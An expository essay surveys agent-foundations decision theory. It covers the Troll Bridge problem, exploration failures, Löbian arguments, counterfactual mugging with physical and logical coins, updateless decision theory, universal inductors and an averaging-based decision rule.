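In the Troll Bridge problem, exploring an action and choosing it have different results. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent crosses as an exploration step, not when it crosses because it expects to do better by crossing. The forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, assigns 10 to crossing safely, 0 to staying put, and −10 to being on the bridge when it blows up. The agent should therefore cross on every step except those on which exploration makes it stay.

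### A bad start that experience confirms

Another forum post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes the easiest way to fail. If the agent starts out believing that crossing is a mistake, it crosses only when it explores, so the bridge blows up every time and experience supports the belief.

Suppose LIEDT explores on 1% of steps and crosses on half of these. If it crosses only when it explores, crossing looks worth −10. If it also crosses whenever it isn't exploring, only about one crossing in 200 is an exploration, so crossing looks worth about 9.9. Each estimate leads the agent to keep behaving the same way, so its starting prices can determine which habit it acquires. LICDT values crossing only by what happens when it explores, so it learns not to cross, whatever it believed at first.

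*Musings on Exploration* considers whether a better way of exploring would help. It goes through the standard methods for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, and finds a troll to defeat nearly all of them.

| Method | When the agent tries an action that looks bad | When the troll blows up the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | on a small random share of steps | the agent crosses because of the random draw |
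| Inflated estimates, plus rarely taken actions | when it has seldom taken the action | the agent crosses because of this rule |
| A bonus for information | when the estimate plus the bonus beats the alternative | the bonus for crossing is above some threshold |
| Thompson sampling | when a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs favours the action | crossing is not the action it ranks highest |

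The essay originally exempted Thompson sampling because it has no separate exploration step. A commenter objected that it still randomises, and the author conceded that a troll could target it too. Suppose the agent gives a 30% chance to crossing being safe and a 70% chance to an explosion. Crossing then has an expected value of −4, so the agent ranks staying higher. But with 30% probability it samples the hypothesis that crossing is safe, and crosses. The bridge blows up, and the agent lowers its probability that crossing is safe.

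Whether these trolls deter the agent depends on its starting beliefs. A reinforcement learner whose first estimate for crossing is high enough will cross by choice and keep succeeding. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore sets two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must end up refusing to cross, no matter what it believed at first, and it must still seem that the agent could cross and be fine. A troll that also punished every crossing not backed by a record of safe crossings would pass only the first test. No agent could build such a record, so refusing to cross would be the right response.

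### How a well-disposed agent learns to refuse

Eisenstat's version passes both tests. It grew out of a conjecture that the lengths of proofs could show what would really follow from an action the agent does not take. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* traces the conjecture to a workshop and gives its nickname, "trolljecture". *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents Eisenstat's refutation. In his problem, the agent gets 5 for staying. For crossing, it gets 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic proves that it gets 10 for crossing.

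If this agent crosses, then Peano arithmetic proves that the payoff for crossing is 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent if the agent crosses. It also proves that the agent crosses, because the first proof can be checked against the agent's code. Together these prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is possible only if it is inconsistent. So the payoff is 0. This whole argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which makes "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 0" a theorem.

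Staying put is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, because it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. The argument extends to agents with probabilities, even though they should be able to judge that an explosion is unlikely and take the risk.

The extension relies on Löb's theorem, as the spurious proof about the two bills did: to prove a sentence, it is enough to prove that it would be true if it had a proof. Let X_n be the sentence "if the agent crosses at step n, its payoff is −10". For an agent using a logical inductor, and for n large enough, the argument runs as follows:

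1. Suppose the deductive process has published a proof of X_n by stage n.
2. Suppose the agent crosses at step n anyway.
3. It does so either because crossing has the higher expected utility or because it is exploring.
4. The inductor believes what the deductive process has proved, so it values crossing at about −10 and staying at about 0. Crossing does not have the higher expected utility.
5. The agent must therefore be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
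6. So if X_n has a proof by stage n, X_n is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, X_n has a proof. The agent finds it, values crossing at −10 and stays put.

Step 4 relies on the agent's trust in its own proofs. If the agent could keep a high estimate for crossing after seeing a proof of X_n, it might cross by choice and survive, and step 6 would not follow.

An agent can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on almost every step, then find the proof and never cross by choice again. The size of the loss hardly matters, because the agent is now certain that crossing ends in an explosion. *Troll Bridge* points out that an agent with exact probabilities would give up the 10 even to avoid a loss of only 0.000001.

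Step 7 needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs that the agent can find in limited time. One commenter doubted that the theorem applies to a system that can prove only finitely many things. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) supplies such a version, though a limited search may still miss the proof it needs. The write-up of the purely logical case applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which another commenter pointed out is not valid in general. The argument here avoids that problem because step 6 has already dropped both suppositions. The result is still less secure for logical inductors than for agents with exact probabilities, because *Troll Bridge* omits the full proof for inductors and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives only a sketch, which its author had not checked in detail.

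The chicken rule leads to the same refusal if the troll punishes crossings that the rule forces. Without such a rule, an agent can reject a good action because of a spurious counterfactual, but adding one allows a troll to cause the same mistake.

### Whether the troll is fair

*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because randomised trials are one of the main ways to learn what causes what, and the troll interferes with learning from them. A person might fail too if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens". The problem also violates the earlier definition of a fair decision problem, since the payoff depends on whether the agent crossed by choice or as exploration.

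This is a good defence of an agent that fails because of a bad start, but it is less convincing against the Löbian argument. The agent in that argument refuses to cross because of how it treats a proof about itself, even though an agent that crossed by choice under the same troll would be safe on 99% of steps.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent's reasoning, arguing that crossing would show that its logic was broken, so it had better not cross. The post's author replied with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but decides it must be a mistake, reasoning that only poor players sacrifice queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The author later conceded that a move that looks foolish can be evidence of foolish moves to come. The reasoning goes wrong only when it is circular, with the player thinking the move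 is foolish solely because of the mistakes a foolish player would make after it. On this view, the proof-based agent may be reasoning sensibly, but the same defense doesn't apply to an agent that can take calculated risks.

The troll's rule also changes to suit the agent. When a commenter noted that the original proof fails if the agent crosses by default, the author answered that the troll could punish default crossings instead. The troll is meant to punish crossing for a reason that supporters of the decision theory under test would themselves call bad. Troll Bridge therefore tests particular theories, and the author allows that it may be too hard.

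### Letting the agent doubt a proof

One remedy is to build an inductor that can keep doubting a sentence after the deductive process has proved it, so that step 4 fails. The 2018 post *Passing Troll Bridge* works out when this is possible. Its payoffs are 1, 0.5 and 0, which only rescales the problem.

An inductor whose prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears probably converges to refusing to cross. The standard algorithm from *Logical Induction* has no such jump, but a trader with very little money can still overwhelm a wealthy trader that favours crossing and tries to hold the price against the proof. The algorithm limits traders' bets by what they could lose, and a trader cannot lose by buying shares in a proven sentence, so the poorer trader can buy an astronomical number of them.

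This loophole also affects the 5-and-10 problem. If there is a proof that taking the $10 bill pays $10, a small trader can use it to overwhelm a wealthy trader that is holding the price down. The loophole doesn't help in the cases that concerned Eisenstat, where the agent has no proof of the payoff.

The post closes the loophole by limiting the number of shares a trader can buy according to its wealth. It then gives one trader, the enforcer, a large starting fortune:

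1. The enforcer buys contracts that pay $1 if the agent crosses safely and are void if the agent stays. It starts buying when the price drops below 51 cents and has staked everything by the time it reaches 50.5 cents.
2. While the enforcer has money, crossing looks worth at least 0.505. Staying is worth 0.5, so the agent crosses.
3. The contracts pay out on every crossing that is not an exploration, so traders who sell to the enforcer lose money on average.

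Only a run of bad luck can bankrupt the enforcer, and giving it more money makes this as unlikely as desired. This is the same method that trapped the agent on the $5 bill, used here to keep it on the better action.

The argument relies on a result about gamblers with unequal fortunes that the author was confident of but did not prove, and it assumes that news of explosions does not arrive faster than news of safe crossings. The designer must also know in advance which trader should get the money. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right solution not to need exploration steps.

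The modified market is no longer a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. The post claims that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* still objects to this kind of remedy. It argues that making the agent trust its proofs more improves its beliefs and removes guaranteed profits for traders, yet makes its decisions much worse, and that no principle about good beliefs explains why the agent should trust its proofs less in this one case. The essay therefore requires an agent to pass the test while giving probability 1 to whatever it has proved.

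### Keeping counterfactuals apart from conditionals

An agent can easily meet this requirement if it has separate counterfactual estimates, meaning that it doesn't calculate an action's value from probabilities conditional on taking that action. It can accept a proof of X_n, lower its conditional estimate for crossing to −10, and keep its counterfactual estimate at 10, so step 4 fails. Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for theories of this kind. He saw no need to find the objectively correct counterfactuals, just as probability theory doesn't need to say which starting beliefs are correct. The main rule would be that a counterfactual about an action the agent takes must match what happens.

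The essay replies that this gives the agent too much freedom, mainly because of its earlier argument about bets that are sure to lose money. Eisenstat came to agree.

Separate counterfactuals may also prevent learning. Suppose a perfect predictor puts 10 in an opaque box only when the agent takes that box alone, and a second box always holds 1. The agent takes the opaque box and gets 10. If it treats the contents as fixed, it concludes that taking both would have paid 11. A trader who bet that taking both would have paid 1 probably loses its money, because the agent never observes that payoff and the market settles the bet by the prevailing opinion. A contract conditional on taking both boxes would have returned the trader's stake.

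The essay proposes a compromise, in which counterfactual and conditional estimates agree in every situation that arises but may differ in ones the agent merely supposes. Take an agent with both estimates for crossing at 10, and repeat the Löbian argument:

1. Suppose X_n has a proof. The conditional estimate falls to −10, but the counterfactual estimate stays at 10.
2. The agent therefore crosses by choice, and the bridge holds.
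3. A proof of X_n would not make X_n true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.
4. No proof of X_n appears, and the two estimates never come apart in practice.

A troll could punish agents whose two estimates differ, but it would then punish anyone who decides differently from an evidential agent. Evidential agents refuse to cross, so nobody could cross safely and there would be no dilemma.

The essay does not construct such an agent. Its example assumes that the two estimates agree, but a real agent would have to learn to make them agree. One possible approach is a new kind of conditional contract that traders do not build from ordinary shares. A proof that crossing leads to disaster would not automatically make the contract on a safe crossing worthless, so its price could keep following the record of safe crossings. This approach gives up the usual formula for conditional probability, even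 where the condition has a positive probability. It would probably still need the chicken rule, and the agent might still refuse to cross if wealth were badly distributed among the traders at the start.

### Stopping before the proof

Another commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof. The post's author replied that the proof is short, while an inductor needs a long time to form good beliefs. An agent that stops early enough to miss the proof will act on poor beliefs. Choosing a policy at an early stage only postpones the problem, because that stage also gets later over time and eventually reaches the proof.

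The commenter also proposed that the agent notice a harmful line of thought and restore its earlier beliefs. The author replied by describing a predictor that rewards one action and punishes every other, but only if the agent has worked out that the predictor does this. An agent that works this out and then erases what it learned no longer knows which action to take, and the predictor punishes it anyway.

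## When learning a mathematical fact makes the agent do worse

In Troll Bridge, a proof harms the agent because of how the agent reasons from the proof to its own action. An agent can also do worse after learning a fact even if it reasons correctly and takes the best action given that fact. This happens when a predictor rewards the agent for what it would have done if the fact had been different.

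### A coin that has already landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the standard example. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of this after the coin has landed tails, when Omega comes to ask for the money. They will never meet again.

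EDT and CDT both refuse to pay, because the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would lose $100 and gain nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. UDT compares the policies using the beliefs from before the toss, so it pays.

This solution works because the agent can consider both outcomes of the toss side by side. *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* describes a smaller version of the problem as two programs. In the first, the agent decides whether to pay the predictor $10. In the second, the predictor gives the agent $100 if the agent pays in the first. An agent that cares equally about both programs pays, for a net gain of $90 across the two. The equal weights are part of the problem, so the agent doesn't have to work them out.

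UDT and the updating theories also disagree about which problems are fair. Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Updateless decision theories* that an updateless agent accepts a problem as fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do after any observation. An updating agent expects the payoff to depend only on what it does after the observation it actually made, and counterfactual mugging violates this condition.

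### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up from the same year, replaces the coin toss with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100. Omega would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd, provided the agent is one that gives up $100 when the digit is even. The digit's parity is a logical coin for an agent that has not calculated it, and a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. For an agent that has calculated it, an odd digit is a contradiction.

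The two judgments conflict if the agent must choose its decision rule before it does the calculation. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an agent that will be able to calculate the millionth digit by the time Omega asks it to pay, but must write its decision algorithm while it still thinks odd and even are equally likely. It would probably write an algorithm that pays even after seeing a proof that the digit has the losing parity.

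### Two inductors and a hidden bit

Garrabrant built a version for logical inductors, and it is the second of his two obstacles. The agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill at every step. It uses an inductor P, and the predictor uses a much more powerful inductor Q. At step n the agent knows a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The predictor will not learn this bit until much later, but it knows exactly what the agent would do given either value. The utility is

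U_n = (A_n + b_n × 100 × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

When the bit is 1, the agent therefore gets a bonus of up to 0.1 if the predictor is confident that it would have taken the $5 bill had the bit been 0. Leaving out exploration, the four possible policies earn the following:

| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
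| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if b = 0 and 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An LIDT agent converges to always taking 10, although the best policy earns almost six times as much. The cause is different from the one in Newcomb's problem with a shared inductor, where the predictor could not foresee exploration. Here it can. If the bonus didn't depend on a bit, exploring into 5 would earn 0.105 and exploring into 10 would earn 0.010, so the agent would learn to take 5. With the bit, the learning goes as follows:

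1. The agent knows b_n when it acts, so it estimates the value of each action given the bit's actual value.
2. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus. Taking 5 earns 0.005 and taking 10 earns 0.010. Exploration keeps both estimates accurate, so the agent learns to take 10.
3. If the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with a bit of 0. Write q for the predictor's probability that it would have taken 5. Taking 5 earns 0.005 + 0.1q and taking 10 earns 0.010 + 0.1q, so the agent learns to take 10 here too.
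4. The predictor knows that the agent takes 10 when the bit is 0, except when exploring. So q is zero on nearly every step, and the agent earns about 0.010.

Step 3 assumes that the agent's exploring with a bit of 1 gives no information about whether it would have explored with a bit of 0. This is plausible because the bit affects the prices that trigger exploration. A stronger predictor doesn't help, because the agent that has to take 5 is never the one that would benefit from taking it.

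### Secrets, poker and binding oneself

Garrabrant admits that the problem looks contrived, but he thinks it comes up all the time. For example, a bit of 1 could mean having a secret. Someone who always answers questions when they have nothing to hide reveals that they have a secret when they refuse to answer. To protect future secrets, they should sometimes refuse when they have no secret, even if this seems rude. Similarly, if a poker player bets heavily only on strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold. Betting on a weak hand may lose money on that hand, but it makes opponents pay when the hand is strong.

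The problem also matters for reflective stability. Before the agent learns b_n, it can predict that it will take 10 either way and earn 0.010, whereas the best policy would earn 0.0575 on average, so it would give up as much as 0.0475 to bind itself to that policy. Nesov describes how a person could do this with the original coin by signing a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if they refuse Omega. An agent that can edit its own code could bind itself without a contract.

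Garrabrant thinks it is a bad sign for a decision theory if an agent using it would prefer a different one, and an especially bad sign for anyone's ability to understand what the agent will do. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* went further and called studying such theories a waste of time, because an AI would soon abandon them.

It is less clear that UDT itself is stable. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) says its author knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would avoid modifying itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

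### Why an inductor cannot go back to its prior

A Bayesian agent could use UDT to solve Garrabrant's problem, because its prior gives each value of the bit a 50% chance. Its later beliefs are this prior conditioned on what it has observed, so the prior already covers every observation it might make.

A logical inductor's beliefs at stage 1000 are not its beliefs at stage 100 conditioned on the theorems that arrived in between, because traders have also gained and lost money and the inductor has learned patterns that no single theorem states. The agent could use its beliefs from before it learned the bit, but it would lose everything else it had learned since then. An early stage is only a cruder set of beliefs about the same questions, not a proper prior. Universal inductors were an attempt to provide one, but Garrabrant reports that they do not work for this purpose.

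*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes the difficulty more generally. UDT is supposed to avoid updating, but thinking for longer is a kind of updating. An inductor's early prices can be badly wrong, so a policy chosen early may be bad. At a minimum, the early beliefs would have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent doesn't commit too soon.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why the same idea is easy for observations and hard for calculations. In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only about the world, so its ability to reason never improves. For the coin toss, it can write down a policy, such as "if tails, pay; if heads, do nothing", which its later selves can follow without further reasoning.

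An agent that is still learning mathematics will become smarter than it is now. It can't write down in advance what to do for every possible result of every calculation, so it has to choose a complicated program that will do the thinking later. A logically updateless agent therefore hands control to a more powerful reasoner that it doesn't understand, whereas the policy an empirically updateless agent hands control to is simple enough for it to understand. To be reflectively stable, the agent needs one set of instructions that is simple enough to follow at the start and that its more powerful later selves will still carry out.

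A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried using proofs instead of probabilities. The example has an agent that can search only short proofs, a predictor that can search medium ones, and a digit whose parity takes a long proof to establish. For each action, the agent adds up the payoffs it can prove it would receive under each parity, and it takes the action with the highest total. It pays Omega because it has a short proof that paying gives −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. If it refused, the predictor could prove that the agent refuses, and the agent could not prove a higher total for refusing.

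The commenter still objected that only an outsider knows the digit is hard to calculate. An agent too weak to calculate the digit is also too weak to prove that it is hard, so it can't rule out a medium proof of the digit's parity, which would lead the predictor to reward every agent. The agent therefore pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Another participant replied that a logical inductor might learn from experience with similar digits that this one is hard. The first commenter agreed that this was possible, and suggested that the agent could then spend a short, fixed time choosing a program to run. But the agent would have to make that choice using its early beliefs, which are poor.

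### Whether the agent should pay

So far, the argument has assumed that paying Omega is the right choice. The intuition against paying is that the agent knows the coin landed tails, made no promise, and gets nothing for its $100. The reply is that paying is part of the policy with the highest expected value, and that the agent would have committed to that policy if asked before the toss. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested imagining that Omega arrives and says it would have handed over $10,000 if the agent had been willing to pay on tails. Anyone hearing this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays. Another commenter objected that the original situation is different because the coin has already landed and no $10,000 is on offer.

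A third commenter offered a more familiar case. You are not at home, so a friend spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and the friend asks for the money back. Most people would probably pay, but others pointed out that you also have a friendship to protect, and you have none with Omega.

In a variant of the problem, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 on both heads and tails, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. This is a good argument against ignoring what one would have done in other cases. It doesn't settle the original problem, because there the agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer.

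*Two Types of Updatelessness* divides these cases into two kinds. In all-upside cases, choosing by earlier beliefs makes the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. One example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the agent. If the agent calculates the prediction first, it will treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this and withhold the million. If it settles on one box beforehand, it gets the million. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, because the gains go to another possible self that the agent no longer believes in. Whether paying is worth it then depends entirely on the prior. The post suggests separate methods for the two kinds, with strong guarantees for the first and a weaker compromise for the second.

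The dependence on the prior can be awkward even with physical coins. Suppose a second predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting this predictor and 1 − p to meeting Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. UDT pays only if p is below about 33%, and it does not change this policy even after it has met Omega and knows that the other predictor is not there. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes the same point with an imaginary world of lizards who reward agents for updating. An agent whose prior gives this world enough weight will refuse Omega on Earth, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth.

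The same essay describes an Omega that comes back every week and always uses the original coin toss. If the coin landed tails, UDT pays $100 a week forever, because if the deal was good once, it is good every time. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent pays forever for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. The essay considers requiring an agent to eventually take into account every fact it learns, so that it would pay for a while and then stop. But an agent that obeyed this rule would have a reason at the start to bind itself to keep paying, and the essay does not endorse the rule.

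With a logical coin, it is also unclear what Omega predicts. For a physical coin, Omega can run the agent's program with "tails" as the input. For a digit of pi, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* proposes that Omega find the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit and replace its output with the opposite parity. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the fact were that zero is even, and concluded that no objective answer exists for how an agent would act if such a fact were false. The result would depend on how Omega edits the program. The post's author answered that the digit is easy to change because little else in the agent's mind depends on it, while changing whether 1 is even would be much harder.

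*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) argues that the editing is especially hard for a logical inductor, whose traders may calculate pi in many different ways, some heavily disguised. Suppose the digit is really 1 and Omega wants to know whether the agent would pay if the digit were 0. In one inductor, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega fails to find and change. This inductor still believes the digit is 1, so its agent can tell it is in a simulation. The agent pays because doing so costs it almost nothing. In another inductor, Omega does change the traders' calculations, so the inductor believes the digit is 0 and its agent refuses. Omega rewards the first agent and not the second, although they differ only in how their traders calculate. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, since Omega is in effect tampering with the agent's prior.

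Even if Omega's prediction is well defined, the agent shouldn't pay in every case. Participants in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* considered an Omega that asks for $1 because the second prime number is not 4. An agent that never gave "the second prime is 4" any real probability has no reason to pay. If the statement is too complicated for the agent to evaluate, the agent should still ask how Omega chose it. A policy of paying loses every time if Omega looks only for false statements and asks for money each time, but it does well on average if Omega picks true and false statements equally often. Some statements are neither obvious nor impossible to evaluate. For example, the agent can partly check "this very large number is prime" by testing small divisors. Running more tests before deciding helps the agent understand the bet, but also makes it more likely to learn the answer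 and refuse to pay.

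## Trying to recover a prior that does not know the mathematics

To be updateless about mathematics, an agent needs beliefs from before it did the relevant calculation. With an ordinary logical inductor, the only such beliefs come from its early stages, which are cruder. One early idea was to build an inductor that never receives any mathematics, so that the agent could always return to it.

### An inductor that sees no theorems

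Benson-Tilsen's agent already used such an inductor, called a universal inductor. *Universal Inductors*, a forum post that hopes to build a logically updateless version of UDT on it, defines it as a sequence of probability distributions P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. The sequence must meet two conditions:

1. A program can compute the probability that P_n gives to any finite prefix, meaning the probability that the string begins with those bits.
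2. Let the k-th bit stand for the k-th elementary statement of a simple logical language, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The probabilities that P_n gives to these statements and their combinations then form a logical inductor whose deductive process publishes nothing.

Unlike an ordinary inductor's, its conditional probabilities obey the usual rules from the start.

Theorems enter only through conditioning. We pair each sentence of arithmetic with a bit, then condition P_n on the bit being 1 for every theorem on the deductive process's n-th list. The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. If the list instead holds theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the same P_n yields an inductor for set theory. This works for any consistent deductive process, hence the name "universal inductor". The post gives no proofs, but describes the claims as close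 relatives of results proved for ordinary inductors. It leaves open whether the limits of two universal inductors must agree up to a constant factor.

The construction seems to give the agent a prior in the Bayesian sense. The agent's mathematical beliefs are P_n conditioned on theorems, so dropping the condition gives the beliefs of a reasoner who has not been told any arithmetic. *The Two Update Problem Part 3* describes an earlier scheme with a similar aim, which samples theories at random and throws out any that a background check finds inconsistent. The resulting probabilities are not coherent, unlike those of universal inductors.

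### Choosing a policy before seeing the theorems

Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent on this prior. At step n the agent outputs 0 or 1, and its utility depends on the infinite string, although a program can work it out from some finite number of bits. The agent has two parts. A deductive part produces a list of mathematical facts. A decision part chooses a policy, which is a function from every list that the deductive part might produce to an output of 0 or 1. It chooses in three steps:

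1. It sorts all infinite strings according to the policy that the decision part chooses in them.
2. For each policy, it computes the expected utility under P_n, conditional on the strings in which it chooses that policy.
3. It selects the policy with the highest expected utility.

The agent then applies this policy to the list. In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, the list might show that the digit is even. The hope was that the decision part, which does not use the list, would still treat both parities as possible and choose to pay.

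Garrabrant judged the attempt a failure. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its string, but the agent needs to be uncertain about what a computation will output. These two kinds of uncertainty differ when the string is the binary digits of pi. A short program prints the whole string. The inductor's limiting distribution, P_∞, gives a positive probability to any string that a program can print, so it gives this one some probability c > 0.

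Every prefix of the string must then have a probability of at least c. As the prefix gets longer, its probability falls towards c, and the difference is the probability that a string matches pi so far but departs from it later. If c is 0.001 and a long prefix has a probability of 0.001001, the chance of a later departure given that prefix is only about 0.1%. This fits with the inductor giving higher probability to simple strings, since a program that prints pi up to some distant place and then departs from it has to specify the place.

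A powerful universal inductor that has seen the beginning of pi therefore has good beliefs about its distant digits, even if nobody has told it that it is dealing with arithmetic. Withholding theorems from the inductor does not make it ignorant of those digits. Garrabrant came to regard uncertainty about theories as mostly a distraction from uncertainty about computations. A commenter replied that studying complete theories had been a useful analogy, because asking what a halting oracle outputs resembles asking what a very long computation outputs, but agreed that it was time to move on.

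### Changing a single digit

The 2018 post that claimed Omega had tampered with the agent's prior started from the same fact but reached a more optimistic conclusion. Suppose an agent uses P_∞, has seen a long initial run of pi's binary digits, and assigns 99.9% probability to the true value of a much later digit. If that digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid on a 0.

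| True digit | Expected value of a policy of paying | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 × $2 − 0.001 × $1 = $1.997 | pay if asked | gains $2 |
| 0 | 0.001 × $2 − 0.999 × $1 = −$0.997 | refuse | loses nothing |

Over many digits, this agent averages $1 per meeting, while an agent that always pays averages 50 cents. It pays only when it sees a wrong digit, which happens only inside Omega's simulation.

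The obvious objection is that an agent in the simulation could not tell that the digit had been changed, because its own calculation would change too. The post answers that Omega would miss some of the traders' disguised calculations. For example, one group of traders might push the price of an obscure sentence to a value that encodes the digit, and another might read the digit back from that price. To keep the deception consistent, Omega would have to alter everything connected with each of these calculations, then everything connected with those things, until it had altered all of mathematics. The post compares this to a program that relies on a standard matrix factorisation, where nobody can say what the program would output if that factorisation did not exist.

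Omega could change only the most obvious calculations. An agent that knows how Omega does this should commit, before Omega simulates it, to paying exactly when its beliefs show signs of the editing. This fails if Omega reasons that, in the world with the other digit, the agent would have seen that digit beforehand and committed to refusing. Either way, the result depends on Omega's procedure. The post concludes that updatelessness about mathematics is more about controlling the predictor's computation than about caring about impossible worlds, and that before committing, an agent should learn whatever Omega will leave unchanged.

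### A mugging without a false digit

A commenter objected that an inductor cannot predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that logical mugging was always meant to involve questions the agent cannot answer in advance. The objection is correct for any agent that could exist, because the table assumes beliefs from P_∞, a limit that no agent reaches. At any finite stage, there are digits to which the inductor assigns a probability of about 50%, and paying then has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. The agent therefore has a reason to commit to paying, and the old conflict returns once it has computed the digit.

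Another commenter constructed a version in which Omega simulates nothing:

1. At an early time, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the parity of a certain digit. Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1, conditional on the digit being odd.
2. At a later time, everybody can calculate the digit.
3. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability p.
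4. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

If Omega predicts correctly, an agent that pays makes 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 on average and one that refuses makes nothing, so the best policy is to pay. But an agent that decides at the later time, using its beliefs at that time, sees that paying on an odd digit only loses a dollar, so it refuses and p is close to zero.

This reply seems to refute the idea that the whole difficulty comes from an ill-defined simulation. Omega conditions on a sentence that it cannot yet settle, as a logical inductor does while it still gives both answers positive probability, so it needs no false mathematics. For a reasoner at that stage, "the world where the digit is odd" is well defined. Once the reasoner knows that the digit is even, the phrase has no meaning until someone specifies what to change. The 2018 argument holds for that second situation, and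 it undermines versions of the problem in which Omega runs an informed agent on a false digit.

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on updateless decisions with limited computing power, reaches a position that fits this division. One post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, holds that there is no objective fact about what one's beliefs would be if the digits of pi were different. It adds that a self with those beliefs could not bind the agent anyway, because it is not in the agent's past. When an action matters because of its effect on another possible outcome, the agent should rely on the beliefs of its latest earlier self that did not know which outcome would occur. A more recent self would dismiss the other outcome as already ruled out, and a much earlier one would prefer to wait and commit with better information.

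### Averaging over many digits

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, a forum post from May 2017, explores whether solving Garrabrant's first obstacle, reasoning about untaken actions, would also provide a substitute for updatelessness that needs no state of ignorance. It assumes a logical counterfactual in the form of an axiom system that can prove what utility the agent would have received under a different strategy. The agent trusts these theorems at least as much as its own intuitions. This settles the 5-and-10 problem by assumption, because if the system proves that taking the $10 bill would have been worse, then it would have been.

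The assumption does not by itself make the agent pay Omega. If the 1,000th digit of pi is even, a sensible counterfactual will not make it odd just because the agent pays. But suppose Omega uses one digit after another. Over the whole series, the axiom system can prove that a strategy of always paying would have earned more than a strategy of refusing. The proposed agent, Average DT, has a finite list of strategies and a small margin ε, and at each step it does the following:

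1. It works out which strategy it used at the previous step.
2. It calculates the average utility that each strategy on its list would have earned so far.
3. If some strategy's average beats the current one's by more than ε, it switches to the strategy with the highest average. Otherwise it keeps the current one.

With Omega's usual stakes, and about as many odd digits as even ones, paying yields more on average, so the agent pays. This calculation changes only the agent's strategy and keeps every digit at its true value, so the proposal doesn't require a description of a world with different mathematics.

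The post proves that Average DT's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy on its list if each strategy's average converges and any two strategies that agree from some step onwards have the same long-run average. Once the averages have nearly converged, the agent stops switching strategies, because the remaining changes are too small to overcome the margin ε. From then on it behaves like one of the strategies, so it earns that strategy's average, and no other strategy can be better by more than ε. If the averages take too long to calculate, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates of them, and the same argument applies.

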